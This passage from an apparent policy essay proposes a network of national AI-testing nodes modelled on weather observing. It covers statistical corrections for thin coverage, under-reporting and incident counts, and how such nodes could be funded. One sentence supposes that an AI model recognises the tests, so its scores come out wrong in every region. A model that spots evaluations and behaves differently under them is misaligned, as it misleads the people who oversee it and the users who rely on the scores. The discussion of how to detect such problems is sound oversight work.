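The Kenyan and Tanzanian nodes each look almost unnecessary when considered alone, but closing both would lose all five Swahili faults. Before closing any node, the network should therefore also check what it would lose without whole groups of nodes, such as all those testing in one language or all those in one region.

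Small differences in the second column mean little, because a score of around 90%, measured with 690 fresh prompts in each run, typically changes by about 1.6 points from one month to the next through chance alone. A quiet year could also make a useful node look worthless, so the network should repeat the exercise as more data comes in.

This test can't measure the value of a node that doesn't exist yet. To estimate that, the network could copy the West African campaign and send a temporary team to test the main products in a new language for two or three months. If the existing nodes could have predicted most of what the team found, a permanent node there can wait. If the team finds many faults but can't grade or explain them consistently, it should fix the tests before the network opens a permanent node.

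## Combining the data and correcting for thin coverage

Even a network that places its nodes carefully will have thousands of readings from some regions and none from others. Staff at the hub have to use these readings to estimate how often a system fails in each region and worldwide. Weather centres solve a similar problem by starting with a prior estimate from a physical model of the atmosphere and correcting it with each new observation. An AI network could use the same arithmetic, but it would need a substitute for the physical model.

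### How an observation changes an estimate

For a single quantity, the rule is:

new estimate = prior estimate + K × (observation − prior estimate)

K = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + observation variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far off a figure typically is. K is close to 1 when the reading is much more precise than the prior estimate, and close to 0 when it is much less precise.

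Suppose the hub's prior estimate is that an assistant gets 4% of medical questions wrong in Kenya, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The Kenyan node then measures 9%, with a standard deviation of 1 point:

K = 2² ÷ (2² + 1²) = 0.8

new estimate = 4 + 0.8 × (9 − 4) = 8%

The uncertainty also falls from 2 points to about 0.9. If Kenya had no node, the estimate would stay at 4%. On a map of failure rates, that 4% would look like a measurement, although it is only what the hub's staff had assumed.

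Staff who are too confident in the prior estimate can give a good reading too little weight. If they had set the prior estimate's standard deviation at 0.5 points instead of 2, K would be 0.2, and the same reading of 9% would raise the estimate only to 5%.

Because AI products can change overnight, the stated uncertainty of an older estimate can also be too small. Suppose the Kenyan node measures 12% the following month, again with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the hub carries forward last month's 8% with its uncertainty of 0.9 points, the new estimate is 9.8%. If staff know that the company has replaced the model, they can widen that uncertainty to, say, 3 points before adding the new reading, which gives 11.6%. Simple checks for unannounced updates would therefore help the hub decide how much weight to give its earlier results.

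### Borrowing from similar regions

In a weather model, a balloon reading also changes the estimate for the surrounding area, and the physical equations carry its effect further as the forecast runs. For AI, the hub would need a statistical model of which regions tend to have similar failure rates. It could then use data from one region to improve its estimates for similar ones, which statisticians call borrowing strength.

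Suppose Tanzania has no node, and its prior estimate is also 4% with a standard deviation of 2 points. Earlier tests suggest a correlation of 0.7 between the two countries, meaning that when Kenya's failure rate is higher than expected, Tanzania's usually is too. The Kenyan reading then changes the Tanzanian estimate as well:

4 + 0.7 × 0.8 × (9 − 4) = 6.8%

The Tanzanian estimate has an uncertainty of about 1.6 points, compared with 0.9 for the Kenyan one. If the correlation had been zero, the Tanzanian estimate would have stayed at 4%.

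Staff have to estimate the correlation from data, such as the results from a period when a temporary team tested in Tanzania. If they guess and set it too high, the map will show a purely Kenyan fault as an East African one.

A hierarchical model extends this to many regions. It places each region in a group, such as countries that use the same product in the same language, and combines the region's own data with the group's average. Suppose the group's average error rate is 4%, and regions are typically 2 points above or below it. A new node grades 20 answers and finds three wrong, or 15%. With so few answers, the region's estimate rises only to about 6%. With 2,000 answers and the same 15% wrong, it would be about 14%.

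### The missing Arctic

Climate scientists have shown that gaps in coverage can distort an average. HadCRUT4, a temperature record from Britain's Met Office and the University of East Anglia, covered about 84% of the globe in recent decades, according to Cowtan and Way (2014), in *Coverage bias in the HadCRUT4 temperature series*. Most of the gaps were at the poles and over Africa. Leaving these regions out of the average amounted to assuming that they were warming at the same rate as everywhere else, but the Arctic was warming much faster.

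Cowtan and Way filled the gaps in two ways. The first, kriging, estimates a missing temperature from the surrounding ones, giving more weight to places where the temperature usually varies with that of the missing location. Several stations close together count for less than the same number spread out, because their readings partly repeat each other. Far from any station, the estimate approaches the global average, much as the estimate for a region without a node stays at the prior. The second method added satellite measurements of the air higher up.

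| Method | Warming from 1997 to 2012, °C per decade |
|---|---|
| HadCRUT4 as published | 0.046 |
| Same coverage, recalculated average | 0.064 |
| Gaps filled by kriging | 0.108 |
| Gaps filled with help from satellites | 0.119 |

The measured trend was about two and a half times as large with the gaps filled. Around a quarter of the increase came from changes to the calculation, including a more recent reference period, and the rest came from filling the gaps. At the time, newspapers and some scientists were discussing an apparent pause in global warming since the late 1990s, and missing data had made the slowdown look greater than it was. Sixteen years is a short period for measuring a trend, and each figure has a standard error of 0.06 to 0.08, so none is statistically distinguishable from zero by the usual test.

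Cowtan and Way tested their methods by hiding known temperatures and trying to reconstruct them. When the nearest data was about 550 kilometres away, kriging had a typical error of 0.68°C, compared with 1.07°C for using the average of the rest of the map. At 1,650 kilometres the errors were 1.03°C and 1.08°C, so kriging barely helped. Leaving out one AI node at a time and estimating its results from the others could likewise show how different two languages can be before data from one no longer helps estimate the other.

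Africa's gaps caused comparatively little error in the global trend. What matters is both the size of a gap and how different the missing places are:

error in the average = unobserved share × (observed average − unobserved average)

An AI network could leave a large group of users unobserved without much error in its estimate of the global failure rate, if that group's systems fail about as often as everyone else's. But nobody can know whether they do without some observations from the group.

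Most later temperature records fill the gaps. *An Updated Assessment of Near-Surface Temperature Change From 1850* (Morice, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) introduced HadCRUT5 in two versions, one with gaps and one that fills them by a method related to kriging. The filled version still leaves a place blank where the available measurements are not enough for a reliable estimate. It shows more warming this century than the version with gaps, mainly because it represents the far north better. Carbon Brief's *Why the new Met Office temperature record shows faster warming since 1970s* reports that the filled version was about 0.1°C warmer than HadCRUT4 for much of the past 50 years, and up to 0.2°C warmer recently. Revised corrections to ocean temperatures account for some of the difference.

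America's NOAA used to leave sparsely observed areas out of its temperature record to avoid errors from guesswork. *NOAAGlobalTemp version 6* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agency added air temperatures from Arctic ships and buoys and filled the remaining gaps. This raised the estimated global warming trend for 2001 to 2023 from 0.211°C to 0.229°C per decade. The estimate for the Arctic was 0.964°C per decade.

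NOAA now fills gaps over land and the Arctic Ocean with a neural network. Yin and colleagues compare it with the previous method using data from August 2023, when reports from part of Antarctica arrived late. Without those reports, the old method estimated that the area was warmer than normal, while the neural network estimated that it was colder. By mid-September, enough reports had come in to show that it had been colder. The network had learned typical temperature patterns from a complete reconstruction of the world's weather since 1950. An AI hub would have no such record to train on, so it would probably have to begin with simpler methods.

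Morice and colleagues compared several temperature records and found that they agreed best where observations were dense and depended more on the choice of method where observations were sparse. They warn that one method's error range doesn't necessarily cover its differences from the others. The hub should therefore estimate thinly covered regions by at least two methods and publish all the results when they disagree.

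### Weighting scores by use

When every region has at least some test results, the hub can correct a global average by weighting each region according to how much people there use the system. Suppose the network makes 5,000 observations of one assistant in three regions:

| Region | Share of use | True failure rate | Share of observations | Number of observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2% | 90% | 4,500 |
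| B | 30% | 5% | 8% | 400 |
| C | 20% | 10% | 2% | 100 |

The true failure rate across all use is:

0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.20 × 10 = 4.5%

If the hub simply divides all the failures it has seen by all its observations, it will typically get:

0.90 × 2 + 0.08 × 5 + 0.02 × 10 = 2.4%

Weighting each region's rate by its share of use restores the 4.5%, but the result is less precise than one would expect from 5,000 observations. Its standard error is about 0.7 points, so the hub could only say that the true figure was probably between 3.1% and 5.9%. The uncorrected average looks more reliable because its standard error is only 0.2 points, but it is wrong by more than 2 points.

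About three quarters of the variance in the weighted figure comes from the 100 observations in region C. If observations cost the same in every region, moving 400 of them from region A to region C would reduce the standard error to about 0.4 points at no extra cost. Spreading all 5,000 observations in proportion to use would reduce it to 0.3.

Without weighting, better coverage can make a product appear to get worse. If the following year the network spread its observations in proportion to use, the raw average failure rate would nearly double, from 2.4% to 4.5%, even though the assistant failed as often as before in every region. To compare two years fairly, analysts should apply the same weights to both, or use only regions that the network observed in both years.

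If region C has no observations at all, weighting can't correct for the gap. The average failure rate without C is 3.1%, and publishing that as a global figure assumes that C is like the other two regions. The hub could give a range instead. If experts think C's failure rate must be between 0% and 20%, the global rate lies between 2.5% and 6.5%. That range is wide, but it doesn't depend on C resembling A and B.

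The weights also depend on accurate usage figures, which come mostly from developers. If a developer reported 60% of use in region A and 10% in region C, the hub would calculate a global failure rate of 3.7% instead of 4.5%, even if the nodes had tested well.

### Why cities seem to have more tornadoes

The questions a node asks can be counted, but nobody knows how many failures users could have reported and didn't. Meteorologists have the same difficulty with tornadoes. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling Framework for Correcting Reporting Bias* (2019) notes that American records systematically undercount tornadoes in rural areas because fewer people are there to see them.

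Potvin, Broyles and colleagues (2022) extended that work in *Improving Estimates of U.S. Tornado Frequency*. They estimate that the central United States had about 1,544 tornadoes a year between 1975 and 2018, of which people reported 680, or roughly 45%. The reported share roughly doubled over the period as populations grew, more spotters and storm chasers went out, the weather service surveyed more damage, and new radars came into use. The number of reports rose, but the estimated number of tornadoes showed no significant trend.

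Such estimates are hard to make because different explanations fit the same count. Fifty reports could mean 100 tornadoes with half reported, or 500 with a tenth reported. To resolve this, Potvin and colleagues assumed that people report every tornado in sufficiently crowded places, and used those places as a baseline to estimate how reporting declined as population density fell.

The result depends heavily on the population density above which reporting is assumed to be complete. This analysis suggested that tornado reporting was almost complete above about 100 people per square kilometre, whereas earlier research in Canada had put the threshold at only 6 or 7. A single model that let both the number of tornadoes and the reporting rate change over time couldn't separate the two, and one version wrongly found that tornadoes had nearly doubled. Analysing short periods separately worked better.

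Reports also understate how strong rural tornadoes are. Surveyors rate a tornado by the damage it does, and a powerful one crossing open fields may hit very little. The researchers estimate that the number of tornadoes capable of at least F2 damage, the third-lowest of six levels, is about three times what the records show. An AI monitoring network could similarly understate how serious some failures are if it rated them by documented harm. The same wrong dose might lead to test results and an official inquiry in a large hospital but leave no written record in a village clinic.

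To estimate how many failures go unreported, an AI network would need a few places where somebody checks for every failure. It could pay pharmacists at ten clinics to compare every dose an assistant suggested with the official chart. If they found 50 wrong doses in a month when staff had reported five, the reporting rate at those clinics would be 10%. Applying that figure to other clinics would be a guess, though a better one than assuming staff report everything. Tornado researchers can use population density, which they know almost everywhere, to adjust their estimate of the reporting rate from place to place. No single measure is likely to predict the reporting of AI failures as well, so the network would need to repeat the checks in different languages and types of workplace.

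### What lies behind an incident count

The number of incident reports from a region depends on four things:

reports = exposure × failure rate × chance of being noticed × chance of being reported

The last figure is the chance that someone who notices a failure reports it. Suppose two regions look like this:

| | Region D | Region E |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 2 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
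| Failures | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share noticed | 50% | 10% |
| Share of those reported | 20% | 5% |
| Reports | 100 | 10 |

Region D has ten times as many reports as region E but half as many failures. Dividing reports by the number of conversations still ranks the regions in the wrong order, because D has 10 reports per million conversations and E has 5, although the assistant fails ten times as often in E. The hub therefore needs both usage figures and a rough estimate of the share of failures that people notice and report in each region.

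An incident's chance of entering a database built from news depends largely on what journalists find interesting. Media reports favour surprising or controversial incidents, according to *From Incidents to Insights*, and people submit only a very small fraction of those to the AI Incident Database. The number of articles attached to an incident doesn't reliably measure public interest. One prolific contributor said they stopped looking for articles when new ones added no information, or when they ran out of time.

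News attention also changes over time. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accident records, cites research showing that coverage per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while such accidents became less frequent. Anyone counting articles could have concluded that flying was getting more dangerous. Official records have gaps too. Aviation has international rules for investigating accidents, yet only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report.

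Attention may raise or lower the count of reported AI failures. More public interest brings more reports, but journalists may lose interest in failures as AI becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that under-reporting is probably much the larger problem, although it doesn't measure either effect.

Counts also depend on how a database defines and groups events. By 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's news monitor listed 14,530 incidents and hazards. For a study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases and found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Duplicates arise partly because the monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of the same event may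 become a separate entry. Agarwal and Nene recommend regular audits to catch errors in incident databases. Such audits would also make the databases' counts easier to compare.

Relying on English-language media adds another bias. A few contributors to the AI Incident Database use translation software to look for stories in other languages, but most submit articles they happen to read. Adding more contributors of the same kind would enlarge the database without correcting this bias. The hub also can't safely give the few non-English incidents a large weight, because those that reached the database were probably unusual. If the only Hausa case is one that an international newspaper covered, counting it 50 times won't reveal what goes wrong in ordinary Hausa conversations.

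Large companies are easy to misjudge for similar reasons. *Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's many users and heavy press coverage could explain the high count even if its products fail no more often than other companies' products.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals, because a constant bias cancels out when analysts compare two periods. This is true if news coverage and reporting habits remain stable. Analysts can't assume that they will, since the reporting rate for tornadoes roughly doubled. AI reporting could change faster, especially if new laws take effect or new nodes begin collecting incidents partway through the comparison.

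### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then checking how many in a second catch carry marks. The same method, capture-recapture, can estimate how many incidents two databases have both missed.

Suppose one database contains 300 incidents, another contains 200, and 60 appear in both. The first database therefore holds 60 of the second one's 200 incidents, or 30%. If it holds 30% of all incidents, the total is:

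300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000

Together the databases contain 440 different incidents, so about 560 are missing from both.

The calculation assumes that appearing in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. News-based databases break this assumption. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably share many of their sources. Suppose there really were 1,000 incidents but newspapers covered only 400 of them, and both databases drew on those 400. They would then share about 150 incidents:

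300 × 200 ÷ 400 = 150

Putting this overlap into the formula gives:

300 × 200 ÷ 150 = 400

The estimate would be right for incidents in the news and would miss the other 600.

Differences in severity cause a similar undercount. Suppose there are 100 severe incidents and 900 mild ones. Each database independently records 80% of the severe incidents but only 10% of the mild ones:

| | In each database | In both | Estimated total |
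|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 64 | 100 |
| Mild | 90 | 9 | 900 |
| All together | 170 | 73 | 396 |

Analysing the groups separately gives the correct total of 1,000, while combining them first gives 396. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) describes a method that divides incidents by period or region, records which reporting systems captured each one, and estimates both the missing incidents and the deaths in them. An AI hub could group reports by severity, language and country, but the estimates would be very uncertain if only a handful of incidents in each group appeared in more than one reporting system.

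Correcting for missing cases can also change a comparison between groups. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) examined cases of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among American military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded rate was 0.57 per 100,000 a year for those sent to the war and 0.38 for those who weren't. Including an estimate of the missing cases raised these rates to 0.76 and 0.44, and the ratio between them from 1.5 to about 1.7. A network comparing AI failures in English and Swahili could likewise understate the difference if a larger share of the Swahili failures goes unrecorded.

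Errors in matching records can instead make the estimate too high. If staff fail to recognise 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the databases describe them differently, the estimated total rises from 1,000 to 1,500. The estimate will also be too high if the two databases are designed to cover different countries, because they will have too few incidents in common.

A recent experiment with AI agents shows the importance of having different kinds of evidence. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system that counted every action. Theodoro shut down and restarted the software that carried the log records, so some actions were never logged, then estimated the count by combining the surviving logs with changes the agents had left behind, such as edited files or sent messages. The estimate's 95% range contained the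 true count in 269 of 277 runs, after Theodoro excluded 23 others over the integrity of their data. Counting all 23 as failures would make it 269 of 300.

With the logs alone, the range contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. Both kinds of log could lose records in the same outage, much as two incident databases can miss a story that no newspaper covered. In separate simulations, Theodoro made the logs slightly more likely to lose actions that also left no visible change. When this extra loss reached a fifth, the range contained the true count less than 20% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so a reader could not have detected the problem from the result.

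An AI network should therefore choose a second list that is as unlike a news database as possible. For example, it could compare nurses' incident reports with a check of patients' files at the same clinics, or users' complaints with failures that a developer found in its own logs. Even these lists may miss the same cases, since a mistake that a nurse didn't notice may not be in the patient's file either. The hub should therefore usually treat the estimate as a minimum, provided that staff have matched the records carefully and both lists cover the same places.

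### Biases that weighting can't repair

Weighting corrects for having too many observations from one group and too few from another. It works only if the observed cases in each group resemble the unobserved ones. Suppose every clinic that reports from rural Kenya has a reliable internet connection and a trained pharmacist. Giving rural Kenya more weight would make those clinics count for more, but it would add no information about clinics without a pharmacist, where mistakes may be more common and harder to notice. To learn about those, the network would have to choose some clinics at random and help them take part.

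Some failures go unreported everywhere because users never discover them or the harm builds up slowly. More incident reports wouldn't reveal how common these failures are if none came from the people affected, so the network would need surveys that include people who have never complained.

Weighting also cannot correct an error that all the nodes share. A faulty answer key, or a model that recognises the tests, can make the scores wrong in every region, so any weighted average of them will be wrong too. The hub would need independent evidence, such as a sample of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

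The hub should sometimes give no number. Mengesha and colleagues recommend this when the plausible values differ by more than a factor of 100 or experts can't agree on a range. Other users of the data would also need to know which figures came from observations. The hub could mark each region on its map as measured, inferred from similar regions or unknown. It could also publish a version of the data without the inferred values, as the Met Office does with its temperature record. A health ministry could then see that the 6.8% for Tanzania came from tests in Kenya, and decide whether to run its own tests before relying on the assistant.

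## Paying for observers in poorer countries

Poorer countries have many of the largest gaps, but they may not gain enough from filling them to justify the cost. Suppose a balloon station costs $200,000 a year to run, and its readings are worth $80,000 a year to the host country and $500,000 to other countries. The world would gain from the station, but the host would lose $120,000 a year by running it. If other countries paid that $120,000, the host would break even and they would still gain $380,000 a year.

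Those figures are invented, but weather observations in one country do benefit others. Florian Pappenberger, ECMWF's director-general, estimates that a denser network in West Africa would give the Caribbean four to five hours of useful forecast time for hurricanes (Jendrischik 2026, *Fehlende Wetterdaten schwächen Warnungen vor El Niño*). Without outside money, West African taxpayers would have to pay for that network. Germany has more reporting weather stations than all of Africa, according to IFR, a financial news service.

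### How SOFF pays for stations

SOFF, the UN's fund for weather stations, opened in July 2022. It gives grants, not loans, in three stages:

1. **Readiness.** An experienced weather service compares the country's stations with the GBON minimum and helps to write a plan. Twenty services act as advisers. Finland's advises twelve countries, and Nigeria's advises four.
2. **Investment.** SOFF pays for new or repaired stations, data links and staff training. A UN agency or development bank manages the project.
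3. **Compliance.** The country receives money towards running costs as long as its stations' data reaches the international exchange.

The third stage addresses a common weakness of foreign aid, which often pays for equipment but not for the batteries, balloons and technicians it needs afterwards. In *Innovating ways to support developing countries*, SOFF's director, Repnik (2026), justifies the payments by calling GBON data a "global public good" and contrasts the approach with charity.

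SOFF has approved about $9.2 million for readiness work in 61 countries, or roughly $150,000 each. Investment averages $5.5 million per country. In Kiribati, a scattered Pacific island state, about $11.1 million is paying for nine surface stations and two balloon stations.

### Slow progress on the ground

By April 2026, 102 countries had asked SOFF for help and 61 were receiving it. Twelve funders had pledged just over $150 million, and SOFF had approved $126 million of investment in 23 countries. WMO's *SOFF in Action* (2026) reports that 26 countries had approved investment by July.

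Far fewer stations were working. SOFF gives these results for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National plans completed | 75 | 49 |
| Countries in the investment stage | 50 | 18 |
| Weather service staff trained | 150 | 333 |
| Surface stations installed or repaired | 55 | 3 |
| Balloon stations installed or repaired | 3 | 0 |

No station had yet received a payment for sharing data, so the most distinctive part of SOFF's design remained untested.

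The accounts also suggest slow delivery. According to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026), SOFF had received $133.4 million by the end of 2025 and passed $88.7 million to the organisations running its projects, which had spent $42.2 million, or 47.5% of what they received. The UN Development Programme had spent 18% of its share and the World Food Programme only 4%. These figures exclude orders placed but not yet paid for. But more than two thirds of the programme spending was transfers and grants, some of which may not have produced a working station yet.

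Buying and installing equipment caused the longest delays, and hiring was also slow. In Mozambique, surveyors rejected a planned site because a nearby 15-metre building shaded it. Contractors in the Solomon Islands had to clear unexploded munitions from the Second World War. Floods damaged existing stations in Cabo Verde. SOFF's steering committee has extended the fund's first implementation period to June 2027.

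In February 2025 the committee postponed requests from three other countries, Bangladesh, Cuba and Zambia, because it couldn't afford them. It approved the requests a year later. Agencies still held unspent grants when the requests were postponed, but SOFF had already committed that money to projects in other countries.

Rwanda is the clearest success. It upgraded its surface stations, connected them to the WMO's new data exchange and went from one compliant station to four. That gain may account for all three stations in the table. Jendrischik reports that Rwandan staff have also launched balloons twice a day since June 2026 from the country's first balloon station, which SOFF paid for. In Madagascar, solar power now keeps the national forecasting centre running through electricity cuts. The Maldives used its SOFF project to help secure $25 million from the Green Climate Fund, a much larger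 UN-backed fund.

SOFF estimates that it needs another $150 million by 2027 to invest in 27 more countries. Closing the rest of the gap in the least developed countries and small island states would take a further $200 million. Sustaining the investments in all 77 would then cost an additional $50 million a year.

### The impact bond and the WMO Commons

SOFF hoped to raise much of this money with a $200 million bond, described in its *Pioneering finance instrument aimed to strengthen resilience and early warnings worldwide* (2025). Investors would provide money upfront so that 30 countries could build stations sooner. Governments and other donors would commit to paying over a longer period, with payments tied to WMO-verified increases in shared data.

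At COP30, the UN climate conference in November 2025, SOFF opened the bond for contributions, but it had no confirmed issuer. Net Zero Investor's *UN bodies aim to fund climate data with $200m impact bond* reported this as a launch. In February 2026 the steering committee was still exploring whether to set up a separate legal entity for the bond, and Repnik expected the first bond at COP31, in November 2026.

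That doesn't seem to have happened. *Overview of ECMWF's activities at COP31* (Beck, 2026) lists the release of a new impact study at SOFF's event on 9 November but doesn't mention a bond. No issuer or sale appears to have been made public by early December. One early backer, the ClimateWorks Foundation, had offered close to $1.2 million, but its vice president said in SOFF's *Time to Scale Up* that the money "only unlocks if more funding comes in."

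Even a successful bond would mainly change when the money arrived. Donors would still have to repay the investors, probably with a return. Early funding can make sense for weather stations, which cost a lot to build. It would help an AI network less, because most of a node's costs are salaries that continue every year.

The WMO Commons, which the WMO announced in May 2026, pays for the parts of the system that countries share, such as data exchange, common standards and the coordination of observing networks. The WMO allocates the money through an annual plan. The United Arab Emirates made the founding contribution and promised more, although the WMO did not state the amount. An AI network would need similar funding for its hub, because no single node has much reason to pay for an exchange they all use.

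### What an AI node would cost

Suppose a Kenyan node runs 20 tests a week, each with 700 prompts in English, Swahili and Somali. It would make this many calls to AI systems:

20 × 700 × 3 = 42,000 a week

At one cent per call, these cost $420. Another AI model grades the answers, and people check 5% of them at three minutes each:

42,000 × 0.05 × 3 minutes = 105 hours a week

The checking amounts to three full-time jobs. At $12 an hour, including taxes, it would cost $1,260 a week, three times as much as the calls.

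A full year might look like this. The salaries and office costs are rough assumptions:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to AI systems | 42,000 a week at 1 cent | $22,000 |
| AI grading | The same number and price | $22,000 |
| Human checking | 105 hours a week at $12 | $66,000 |
| New questions | A quarter replaced each year; 10 minutes per question in each language, at $12 an hour | $21,000 |
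| Permanent staff | Five people at $30,000, to run tests and handle incident reports | $150,000 |
| Accounts, phones, storage and security | | $20,000 |
| Office, legal advice and travel | | $40,000 |
| **Total** | | **$341,000** |

Paying people accounts for about 70% of the total cost, and calls to AI systems account for 13%. The node could save around $80,000 by running the full tests once a month and a much smaller set every week.

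The budget assumes that each call costs one cent. That is reasonable for a short question, but an agent working through a long task can use far more computing. At ten cents a call, the calls would cost $218,000 a year, almost as much as the staff. At $1 a call, they would cost about $2.2 million, so a node could afford to run agent tests only occasionally or with far fewer tasks.

Checking 5% may also be too little. People would check only 35 answers per test in each language. If the AI grader were wrong 15% of the time, as it was in Telugu in the joint government exercise, one week's checks would measure that error rate only to within about 12 percentage points. Staff could combine several weeks of checks to get a more precise estimate. But if they needed to check 20% of answers, the node would need 12 full-time graders instead of three.

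Nodes in all 77 least developed countries and small island states would cost about $26 million a year, roughly half of SOFF's estimate for sustaining weather stations there. The cost could be lower if some countries shared testing staff. Hiring would probably be the slowest part, as it has been for some SOFF projects. A good engineer in Nairobi could also leave for a technology company that pays several times as much.

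### Paying nodes for results

A fund for AI nodes could borrow SOFF's three stages. An experienced institute, such as Singapore's, could spend a few months helping a country identify its main AI products, its languages and the skills it lacks. The fund would then pay to set up the node and train its staff, and after that would pay the node each year for the results it shared.

Deciding what counts as a result is harder in AI monitoring than in weather observation, where a centre can count the readings that arrive and compare them with a physical forecast. If a fund paid AI monitoring nodes for each incident report, some would send trivial ones. A node paid for each test could run the software without ever reading the AI's replies.

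The fund should therefore pay for complete test records that arrive on time, and have another node regrade a sample of them without seeing the first scores. For incidents, it should pay the node to keep a reporting channel open and answer the people who use it, regardless of how many reports come in. It should also keep paying basic salaries when results are late, because a node that has fallen behind after losing its engineer needs the money to hire another.

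### Who should pay

Rich countries have a weaker self-interested reason to pay for AI monitoring abroad than for weather stations. A country that funds weather stations abroad benefits at home because, according to SOFF, additional observations improve forecasts around the world within three to four days. Norway would gain much less from paying for a Hausa test of a Nigerian bank's chatbot, unless the test revealed a fault that also affects Norwegian users.

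Developers have more to gain, because a node finds faults in the products they sell. This is a good argument for charging them, but every source of money carries risks:

| Source | Risk to independence | Risk to continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Donor governments | A donor may discourage tests that embarrass its own companies | Budgets change after elections or in a crisis |
| A levy on developers | Companies may lobby over the rate or what nodes test | A new government may repeal it, or sales may fall |
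| Free model access from companies | A company can attach conditions or treat the node's account differently | The company can withdraw access after a bad result |
| Philanthropy | Some donors' wealth depends on AI companies | Grants often last only a few years |

Donor governments could start a fund quickly, as they did with SOFF, but recent cuts show how unreliable they can be. *One Glimmer of Hope from COP31* (Pardikar, 2026) reports that the United States owed the WMO about 30.1 million Swiss francs in contributions for 2025 and 2026. New pledges of public money to help developing countries deal with climate change fell by more than 70% in 2026, according to Resilience's *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (2026).

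Depending on a single donor is particularly dangerous. The CVE catalogue gives every publicly known software flaw an identifier, so that security teams worldwide know they are discussing the same one. The US government paid the non-profit MITRE to run it. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the catalogue's board that the contract would expire the next day. The government extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment, and some board members announced a foundation to find other funders.

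If the CVE contract had lapsed, the same flaw might have ended up with different numbers in separate catalogues. An AI network would face a similar danger, because its nodes need one list of product and version names. SOFF is less vulnerable to the loss of one funder than CVE was. Its largest funder, Norway, accounts for 19% of pledges, so losing Norway would shrink the fund but not close it.

A small levy on AI developers' sales would be enough to pay for observers in poorer countries. Fees from drug companies already pay for much of the US Food and Drug Administration's work on new medicines, and airlines in many countries help pay for aviation forecasts through navigation charges. If AI developers had combined annual sales of $100 billion, a levy of 0.01% would raise $10 million a year, enough for about 29 nodes.

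The countries with the largest developers might refuse to collect a levy on AI companies. Other countries could charge for sales within their borders, but the poorest would raise very little, so richer countries would have to share some of what they collected. A legislature should set the rate, and the money should go into a common fund. Companies could then see the results but not negotiate over which products a node tests.

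Free access to AI models would save at most $22,000 of the $341,000 budget, or twice that if it also covered grading, which is too little to justify much loss of independence. A company that knows which account belongs to the node could also give it better service than ordinary customers get. Nodes should therefore buy ordinary accounts for their regular tests. Free access would be more useful for expensive agent tests, as long as staff repeated some of the tasks through a paid account.

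Foundations can decide faster than governments and may fund work that no ministry wants, such as testing a government's own chatbot. But their priorities change, and some have a financial interest in the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, owns a large share of OpenAI. Such a foundation could give to the common fund without choosing which nodes it supports or which tests they run.

Several funding sources would be safer than any one alone. The network could limit each donor to a quarter of its income and keep half a year's costs in reserve. If a donor providing a quarter of the income withdrew, the reserve would cover the loss for two years. A new network might have to exceed the limit at first, since it may begin with only one or two donors, but it should set a date for meeting it.

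### Existing money for AI testing

Nothing like SOFF appears to exist for AI. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British government fund AI research in Africa, including work on safety, through a programme called AI for Development. Four AI companies and several philanthropists started the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million for research, including research on better ways to test advanced models. Neither provides lasting support for national observers that test products on sale.

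In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries with AI skills, data and computing power. If governments create it, 1% of the fund, or $30 million, would pay for nodes in all 77 countries for more than a year. But a fund for spreading AI could easily neglect testing, because ministers can publicize a new computing centre more easily than a list of AI errors.

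Weather networks have the same problem. Mathew Barlow, a climate scientist quoted by Pardikar, says that maintaining existing infrastructure rarely gets as much attention as new technology. At COP31, the UNFCCC's *Draft text on SBSTA 65 agenda item 3 Research and systematic observation* (2026) expressed concern about "declining support" for long-term observing networks. According to Pardikar, the final outcome called on countries to increase their support.

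### More urgent needs

A health minister might reasonably object that a poor country has better uses for the money. If a nurse costs $6,000 a year, a $341,000 node costs as much as about 57 nurses. The nurses' value is obvious, while a node may find nothing serious for months.

Foreign funding only partly answers the concern that money for observers could have paid for nurses. Donors have limited budgets, and a government that funds a node may give less to something else. Foreign money also doesn't increase the number of skilled people. The Swahili-speaking pharmacist who checks an assistant's answers would otherwise be working in a hospital.

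A better reply is that people in these countries already use AI, including in clinics and schools. If ten million Kenyans use the systems a node tests, the node costs about three cents per user a year. A ministry about to buy an assistant for every clinic could learn from the node's results that the assistant gives unsafe advice in Somali. The ministry could ask the supplier to run the tests instead, but would then have to trust the supplier's account of its own product.

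The objection is much stronger in a country where few people use AI. With 100,000 users, the same node would cost $3.41 per user. Such a country could begin with one trained person in its drug safety centre, who would take reports of AI failures and pass them to the network. A node in a neighbouring country could run a few tests in the main local language, and the country could decide later whether it needed its own node.
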